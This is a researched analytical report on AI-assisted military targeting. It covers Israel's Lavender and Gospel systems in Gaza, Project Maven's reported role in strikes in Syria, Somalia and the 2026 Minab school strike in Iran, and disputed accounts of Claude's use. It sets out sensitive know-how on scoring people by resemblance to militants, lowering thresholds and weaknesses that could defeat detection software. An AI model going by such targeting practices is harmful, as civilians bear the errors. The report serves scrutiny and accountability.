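The article relies partly on foreign press reports, so it adds little independent evidence about how well Maven works. Its praise may also partly serve to encourage reform in China. Its list of weaknesses is more interesting because it matches what Maven's users have reported about snow and unfamiliar terrain, and it suggests where a Chinese commander might try to defeat the software. Zhang and Li do not discuss whether China's systems have the same problems.

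### Central offices, bought platforms and front-line development

Central offices are good at providing things that every unit needs but no single unit would buy, such as secure computers, expert staff and audits of outside models. AMIAD's rapid hiring shows that a government can attract experts. The offices are much worse at changing organisations they do not control. The JAIC could not direct the services' spending, AMIAD shares responsibility for military AI with the procurement agency, and RUSI's first recommendation for Britain is to give its central office more authority. Direct access to a minister helps, but the French case suggests that control of the budget matters too.

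Buying a finished platform is the fastest way to give many headquarters the same tools. NATO took about fifteen months to get from the contract to its technical milestone, with a very small team. Britain announced its targeting web two months after NATO signed, and RUSI still found gaps in it in November 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to Britain, which is trying to connect weapons and sensors as well as headquarters. The disadvantages of buying appear later, when the customer wants to change supplier or finds that the standard workflow does not fit its own rules. NATO's purchase also did not establish how well the system identifies targets.

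Front-line development produces the best data and the quickest corrections, because users who get bad results complain at once and have a strong reason to want improvements. It is poor at measuring mistakes that users do not notice, and tools that suit one war may fail in another.

The three approaches can be combined, and Ukraine already puts its front-line data under a central office. Britain has access to that data and could use it to find out how well Ukraine's experience applies elsewhere. The ministry could train a model on Ukrainian footage, then test it on images of other terrain, with decoys and civilian lorries mixed in with the targets, before any unit relied on it.

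## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

Ukraine's software mostly helps soldiers find vehicles and troops. In Gaza the Israeli army also used software to suggest which buildings armed groups were using and which people belonged to those groups. Yossi Sariel, an Israeli intelligence officer, had argued for this approach in *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.". He commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Davies and McKernan, in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*, traced the book to him through a private Google account. (The IDF is the Israel Defense Forces.)

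Sariel argued that people are a bottleneck in both finding new targets and approving them. However many people an army assigned, he wrote, they could not "produce enough targets per day" in a war. He proposed a "target machine". People would choose features that suggest someone is a militant, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known one or changing phones every few months. Software would combine hundreds or thousands of these features and eventually find new ones by itself. According to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, Sariel thought this could yield tens of thousands of targets while people still decided whether to attack.

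Under this plan, software can remove the first bottleneck, but every extra target lengthens the queue for approval. The army then has to find more approvers or spend less time on each target.

### The target directorate

In the 2014 war in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of striking 100 to 200 a day, according to intelligence sources cited in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* explains that the army created a target directorate of hundreds of officers and soldiers in 2019 to build a "bank" of targets before the next war.

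Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the directorate's AI produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. His comparison exaggerates the effect of the software, because hundreds of extra staff and the pressure of a war would have raised the number anyway. Even so, the air force ran short of targets again after ten days. Fire Factory, which helps plan air strikes, was first used in combat during the same conflict, according to IEMed (2025).

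By 10 November 2023 the army had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day and roughly four times the daily rate of 2014. One member of the directorate told +972 that the staff worked like a factory and that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. A wrong target counts as much as a right one under that measure, which has the same flaw as counting Maven's users.

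### Scoring buildings and people

The two best-known systems are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. The table combines press and research accounts with the IDF's official description (2024).

| | The Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Buildings and other structures | People |
| Reported inputs | Drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance, public sources | Phone contacts, locations, social ties and other data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents |
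| Reported output | Recommended sites to attack, including suspected militants' homes | A score from 1 to 100 for how likely someone is to be a militant |
| The army's description | A tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research | A database that connects existing intelligence |

Little is public about how the Gospel reaches its recommendations. More is known about Lavender, mainly from journalists' sources. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, say Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. The developers give the model data on a small number of confirmed militants and on everyone else, whose status is unknown. The model learns what distinguishes the confirmed militants and scores other people by their resemblance to that group. Users then choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

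A model trained this way has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so its developers cannot simply count the civilians it scores too highly. Someone has to investigate a sample of the results by hand.

Recognising a launcher is much easier than identifying a member of Hamas's military wing. An analyst can check a detection model's box against the picture, but a picture rarely shows whether a man belongs to the wing. A high score means that his data resembles that of known members. +972's sources said that the data of police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people with second-hand phones could also do so.

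People also disagree about who counts as a member of Hamas. One source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without pay, or who left it years ago, is an operative. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative". If so, the model was trained to identify some civilians as operatives.

This also weakens the separation between identification and validation. Once staff label a man a member of an armed group, they have answered much of the legal question, so a mistaken score is especially dangerous.

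### What six officers told +972

The Lavender report relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. None of them is named, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims.

They said the army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long investigation of each one. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. About two weeks into the war, it allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target entered his family home.

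| Subject | Reported figure | Who said it, or how they knew |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | As many as 37,000 | Four of the six officers; one called it the peak |
| Error rate | About 10% | Staff checked a random sample of several hundred |
| Time per approval | About 20 seconds | One officer, "B.", speaking of alleged junior militants |
| Civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Up to 15 or up to 20 | One officer gave each number |
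| Civilian deaths allowed per senior commander | More than 100, on several occasions | Several officers |

The figure of 37,000 is the number of people the software marked, not the number the army attacked or killed. The officers' accounts differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another said it took a few weeks for everyone on Lavender's list to enter the tracking system.

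An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 of the 37,000 did not belong to the group. The real number may be higher, because the sample might not represent the longest list. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that at times a broader definition of "operative" included police and civil defence workers.

The totals also suggest a higher error rate. In 2023, +972 reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If Lavender was right about 90 percent of the 37,000 people it marked, it had found 33,300 militants, more than the estimate. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, could account for the difference, but only if Lavender missed almost nobody. It seems more likely that the army used a looser definition or a lower threshold for the longest list than for the sample.

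The 20-second check was only meant to confirm that the target was a man, usually from his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. If, for example, Lavender marked 900 militants and 100 other people, 30 of them women, the check would remove the women and reduce the error rate from 10 percent to about 7 percent. B., who reported having "zero added value as a human", said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, which the check could not detect.

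The officers said they were instructed to treat the software's output almost as an order. B.'s trust in the software did not come from carelessness, so "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

The army could probably have checked targets more thoroughly. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people would have taken about 6,200 hours, or five days for 100 people on 12-hour shifts, and the target directorate had hundreds of staff. The army could not have given each junior militant the long investigation it once required for a commander. One officer defended the practice by saying that a junior militant was not worth that time and that the army accepted the errors.

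### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejects most of this account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said it had no AI system that identified militants or tried to predict whether someone was one, and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

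The IDF's longer explanation, updated in October 2026, describes several human checks. An analyst must independently examine the basis for the Gospel's suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. Staff then assess the expected civilian harm of that particular attack before a commander decides whether to strike. A person cannot be treated as a target only because they are listed in Lavender.

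These statements describe rules, whereas the officers described what they did in the first weeks of a war. Both accounts could be partly true if commanders relaxed the rules or staff ignored them. But the denial that the army uses AI to predict membership is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture, "Col. Yoav", who led Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the colonel said, adding that people made the final decisions.

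The army has also changed how it describes the Gospel. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The army later said the system only points analysts towards objects worth researching.

The IDF told the Washington Post, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". That is possible for an individual strike, since an analyst with better information may choose a better target. The IDF's explanation gives no evidence of how often analysts reject the software's suggestions, which would help to assess the claim. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

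### Errors and permissions

Most of the civilian deaths that the officers described would have happened even if Lavender had made no mistakes. Officer A. gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 1,000 such houses and kills everyone inside. If 10 percent of the marked men are also civilians, the strikes kill 10,100 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent 100 strikes and save 1,100 civilians. The other 9,000 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants, because commanders had decided that ten civilian deaths were acceptable.

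A limit of five deaths would have stopped every strike in this example. B. said the army reduced its limit from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks on families' homes very difficult, and then raised it again. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said the usual limit for a low-level commander in that campaign was zero.

People also chose when and how to attack. According to the officers, the army bombed junior militants at home because they were easier to find there, and used unguided bombs to save expensive ones. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

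Some errors came from the software. +972 reports that it miscounted the people in houses, and that bombs sometimes hit a home after the target had left. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) describes another tool that estimates how many civilians remain in an area before an attack. A longer Human Rights Watch analysis (2024) examines whether the tool's mobile-phone mast data is accurate enough for military decisions. If the tool misses people whose phones are off, an officer who tries to stay within the limit on civilian deaths may still exceed it.

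The threshold belongs in both categories. Lavender made the wrong identifications, but people lowered the threshold and knew that it would mark more civilians.

Many strikes needed no inference about individuals. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. Former intelligence officers said these attacks were meant to put pressure on civilians, while the air force said each had a legitimate military target.

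Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that political leaders wanted mass destruction and AI supplied the means. He cites a report that the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, about 48 hours into the war, that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and had no approved list of 5,000. Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets" and told him to bring down buildings.

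The exchange supports Ben Daniel's view that the pressure came from policy. It is weaker evidence that AI was indispensable, because an army willing to bomb without targets does not need target-finding software. AI was probably more important for the attacks on junior militants, whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war.

### The legal dispute

The two sides disagree more about facts than about law. The military says a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and officer A. agreed. The military also says its procedures forbid approving strikes by category and require officers to judge proportionality for each strike. If officers applied a fixed limit of 15 or 20 deaths to every junior militant, they broke the army's stated rules and very probably international law.

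Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. A strong reason to agree is that a known error rate makes misidentifying civilians predictable, so a commander who skips a feasible check cannot call the mistakes accidents. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Israel has not joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not define how much doubt triggers the rule.

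The best defence of the software is that human analysts also make mistakes, and the law requires feasible precautions rather than certainty. B. trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Comparing the software with human analysts is fair, but it requires an error rate for analysts working without Lavender, which neither B. nor the army has supplied. The comparison also cannot justify a high limit on civilian deaths.

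Ben Daniel objects more broadly that the law examines attacks one at a time, so thousands of strikes could each look defensible while together devastating a population. He and *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) call the result genocide, an accusation Israel rejects. The charge depends on intent to destroy a group, which Lavender's error rate can neither prove nor disprove.

### Later evidence and the suppliers

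Sariel announced his resignation in September 2024. Israel Hayom (2024) reported his admission that Unit 8200 had gathered detailed information about Hamas's plans but had failed to overturn the army's assumptions. Lack of data was not the main problem before 7 October. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post's investigation, reports that senior officers had argued over whether the focus on AI had weakened Israeli intelligence.

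In September 2026, Abraham and Szor introduced their documentary in *‘NAZA’* (2026). The film is named after the army's Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. It contains interviews with 24 Israeli intelligence and military insiders, according to Sight and Sound's *NAZA* (2026), many more than the original six. However, Abraham also reported the Lavender story, so the film is not fully independent confirmation of it.

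By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000 in January, after disputing the ministry's counts during the war. Neither figure shows how many people died in strikes that AI helped to plan.

The army has continued to expand its use of shared data. During the later campaign in Iran and Lebanon, the commander of its Matzpen software unit told Ynetnews, in *Seconds that save lives*, that everyone from headquarters to pilots now had the same system and data.

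Much of the computing comes from American companies. In July 2024 an Israeli colonel confirmed that the army used commercial cloud storage and AI services in the war. Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data for its incursion* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the suppliers. The army may depend on general cloud services to store and search the data that a system like Lavender needs, but supplying those services does not mean that a company built Lavender.

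Microsoft has gone furthest in restricting its services. In September 2025 it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence for parts of a Guardian report on the mass storage of Palestinians' phone calls. Fialkov (2026) reports in *בשל סערת המעקב של צה"ל* ("Because of the storm over the Israeli army's surveillance") that in June 2026 Microsoft completed an outside investigation and tightened its oversight of defence contracts. Adelson (2026) adds in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* ("After the storm over the Israeli army and 8200") that Microsoft will apply stricter human-rights checks to security customers worldwide and give employees new ways to report concerns.

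## US strikes in Syria, Somalia and Iran: what is known of AI's part

Six Israeli officers have described how they used Lavender. Much less is public about American strikes, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used AI. But reporters and monitoring groups have learned some details of a raid in Syria, two years of strikes in Somalia and the bombing of a school in Iran.

| | Barisha, Syria, 2019 | Somalia, 2017 to 2019 | Minab, Iran, 2026 |
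|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Reportedly detected a vehicle that people had missed | Marked people and vehicles in drone video | Reportedly recommended the site as a target |
| What people decided | The ground commander called in an attack | Officers approved more strikes, under looser rules | Staff put the building on a target list and commanders approved the strike |
| Harm | Two men dead, one maimed | At least 79 civilian deaths in two years, by one count | At least 156 dead, most of them children |
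| What remains secret | The second official review and Maven's output | Which strikes used Maven | The Pentagon's full investigation and any software output |

### The car at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was riding home through the village of Barisha with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

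Shabibi draws on Manson's book for the detection and on an interview Barakat gave to the American broadcaster NPR for the attack. The vehicle that Maven detected was very probably Barakat's, but this depends on matching the two accounts.

If the software was used that night, it correctly detected a vehicle. Someone still had to judge who was inside and whether they threatened the troops on the ground, which detecting a vehicle does not establish. Testers would count a missed vehicle as a failure, but missing this one might have saved two lives. Extra detections are useful only if the people who receive them can tell civilians from fighters, and a commander in the middle of a raid has little time to do that.

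The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Outsiders did not know to ask about Maven's role for more than six years, until Manson's book disclosed it in 2026. It is still unclear what label the software put on the car, how long the commander considered it, and whether anyone looked for signs that the men were civilians.

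### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Maven arrived at an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used. Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the country go back to 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The Intercept published the same investigation under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The table uses the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and its third row is calculated from them.

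| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | Up by a third |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up by at least 40% |

The larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

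The larger share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful in one period, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the other. If the risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

Maven might have increased the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up targeting, but so might the looser rules the United States had adopted about nine months earlier. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants, although the White House would not confirm or deny the change. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the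 military began to use more private contractors.

The timing suggests that the new rules contributed to the rise in strikes. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after the president's declaration. If that count is comparable with Airwars', strikes had already risen from about two a month to nearly four before Maven could have had much effect. They then rose to more than six a month, possibly because of Maven, the new rules or a change in the war itself.

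The first analysts to use Maven in Somalia soon gave up on it, so it probably led to few strikes in its first months. But Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. If the checks there were weaker, a bad detection was more likely to go unnoticed.

So the analysis can't show that AI increased the harm. Shabibi doesn't claim that it does, though the headlines suggest it. The investigation's more careful conclusion is that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somalia figures don't support this claim, but they don't refute it either, because the toll per strike might have risen even further without Maven.

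The casualty figures also have weaknesses. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so part of the rise may reflect a change in how researchers collected reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that almost 19 years of strikes killed 91 to 167 civilians, counting only cases in which Airwars judged the reporting fair or US forces confirmed the harm. The minimum figures in the new analysis total 104 for four years alone, more than the lower estimate for the whole campaign, so the analysis probably includes weaker reports that the Airwars estimate excludes. Those reports would distort the comparison only if they were more common in one period than the other.

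The official figures were no more reliable. In 2019 US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, Amnesty had investigated only five of those strikes and alleged 14 civilian deaths.

A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Researchers can't make this comparison because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified. Later periods will be even harder to study. US forces carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, but Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

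### More than 1,000 targets in a day

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, US commands were already using Maven Smart System for far more than marking objects in video. CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had probably prepared many of those targets before the war.

Maven apparently had some part in most of the US campaign in Iran. Hudson (2026), citing Reuters, writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes there. But the linked Reuters story is dated 20 March, when the 38-day campaign was only a little more than half over, so it can hardly be the source of a final total.

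"Supported" can also mean several things. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system combined data, matched units to targets, and proposed munitions and directions of attack. Staff could use most of these functions on a target that a person had chosen years before, so we cannot tell from the 13,500 figure how many targets the software found.

Accounts of what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did are harder to reconcile. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News (*Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*) that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up lists of targets. Both accounts could be partly true if Claude summarised or ranked targets from existing lists. The source also had an obvious reason to play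 down the company's involvement, because by then the public was asking whether AI had chosen a school as a target.

### The school at Minab

In the first hours of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran, near a military base. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission later said at least 156 people were killed, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), though another outlet gives the mission's figure as 157.

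President Trump at first tried to blame Iran for the school strike. By 11 March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found that an American "targeting error" was responsible, according to *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026). The military began a fuller investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike. CNN later reported that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October.

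The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime at the school. It said US forces also carried out a strike that killed 22 people at a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. In the same report, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

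According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that US forces intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the possibility that they hit it by accident while attacking the base. The strike could still have resulted from a targeting error, because a crew can deliberately hit a building that their commanders wrongly believe to be military. The mission called the strike an "indiscriminate attack". An honest mistake about the building would not remove the duty to take feasible steps to verify that it was a military target.

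### A building with an outdated label

The evidence about the target data comes mostly from anonymous sources but is fairly consistent. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school was on a US target list and that the military may have mistaken it for a military site. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, cites a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still labelled the building as military years after it had become a school.

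The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, described two central failures. An intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years before the strike, but staff preparing the attack missed the note. The military's systems also failed to exchange data. Maven is promoted mainly for bringing scattered information together, yet the most important piece did not reach the people who needed it. Perhaps nobody had connected the relevant system to Maven.

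If these reports are right, the strike went wrong because the later checks started from a wrong label, as with the fuel lorry in the launcher example. The no-strike list should have protected the school separately, so either the school was missing from it or the check against it failed.

Haste alone is a poor explanation for the Minab strike. US forces hit the building in the opening hours of the war, so planners had probably selected it beforehand and could have looked at recent images of it. But preparing 1,000 targets for one day leaves less time to recheck each one than preparing 100. A list of 1,000 targets that was 99.9 percent correct would still contain one mistake, so this one strike doesn't show whether Maven made such mistakes more or less common.

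### Whether Maven recommended the school

Bloomberg provided the most direct report of an AI output. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The Pentagon has not published the output. When Futurism asked in March whether AI had played any role in the strike, the Pentagon refused to confirm or deny it.

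Even if the report is correct, the word "recommended" does not identify the cause of the mistake. A detection model could have wrongly marked the building in new imagery. The software could also have taken the building from the outdated database and ranked it high on a list, repeating an old human error. Or a language model could have summarised the reports on the site and left out the one that mentioned a school. Each mistake would need a different remedy, and better image recognition would not prevent the second or third.

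Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame*) in March that the fault was human. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) makes a similar argument in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, citing a US strike that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and another that killed 10 civilians in Afghanistan in 2021 after US forces misidentified them. The 2015 strike happened before Maven existed, so the armed forces can make this kind of mistake without AI.

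This argument is right about responsibility, because people chose the data, the software and the checks, but it is less convincing as an account of what happened. If Maven presented an old label as a new recommendation, reviewers may have trusted it more than they would have trusted a database entry with a date on it. The software would then have contributed to the strike, even though it did not create the original error.

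Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that people approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he too believed a human had made the final decision. Both are probably right, but human approval was already part of Maven's workflow, so it would be more useful to know what the approver saw and whether any of it could have revealed the school.

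Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. AI verification could work well if the software compares old labels with recent images and alerts staff when a military building seems to have become a school, but it will confirm the mistake if it checks the target list against the same outdated database. The article also noted that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike.

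### Approval and control

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS is more optimistic and argues that Maven Smart System can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

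The witnesses' warning fits the Minab strike better. By Cooper's account, people approved the strike, but they did not catch a label that was years out of date.

The strike doesn't prove CSIS wrong, though. Slower targeting also failed at the medical facility in 2015, and Maven may have prevented mistakes unknown outside the Pentagon. CSIS's claim is about the quality of thousands of decisions, and the much-quoted speed figures from exercises can't settle it because they don't measure mistakes.

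The witnesses' concern is easier to test in a particular case, such as the Minab strike. An officer controls the decision if they could realistically have stopped the strike for a good reason, which requires access to contrary evidence and time to read it. If investigators found that the officer who approved the Minab strike could have opened the analyst's note with one click, they could reasonably blame that officer or the deadline. If no one on the approval chain could open the system that held the note, the approval step was unlikely to prevent the strike.

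### Records that would settle the matter

Most of the disagreements about these strikes are about facts that military computers may have stored. The following records would resolve them.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The software and model versions that staff used for each strike | Whether AI had any part in it |
| The original output, with its label, score, threshold and time | Whether Maven marked Barakat's car as hostile, or just as a vehicle |
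| The source and date of every fact behind a recommendation | Whether the school came from new imagery or an old database |
| Questions to the language model and its answers | Whether Claude proposed, ranked or only summarised targets |
| What each reviewer opened, for how long, and what they changed | Whether approval involved an independent check |
| The no-strike check and the estimate of civilian harm | Why the school's protected status did not stop the attack |
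| All proposed targets, including those that staff rejected | How often people overruled the software |
| Investigations of harm after strikes with and without AI | Whether the software made strikes safer or more dangerous |

The Pentagon could give much of this to Congress or an independent investigator without publishing it. It could also publish summary figures, such as the share of recommendations that officers rejected, with little risk of exposing a sensor or an informant. The Senate committee's draft framework would require some of these records.

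Records of AI's part in older strikes may not exist. In February 2024 US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars later asked whether AI had assisted the strike that led to one man's death, and a military spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. AI's part in the Minab strike should be easier to reconstruct, because the strike is recent, investigators have interviewed service members who took part, and Maven Smart System tracks each target on its board from nomination to damage assessment.
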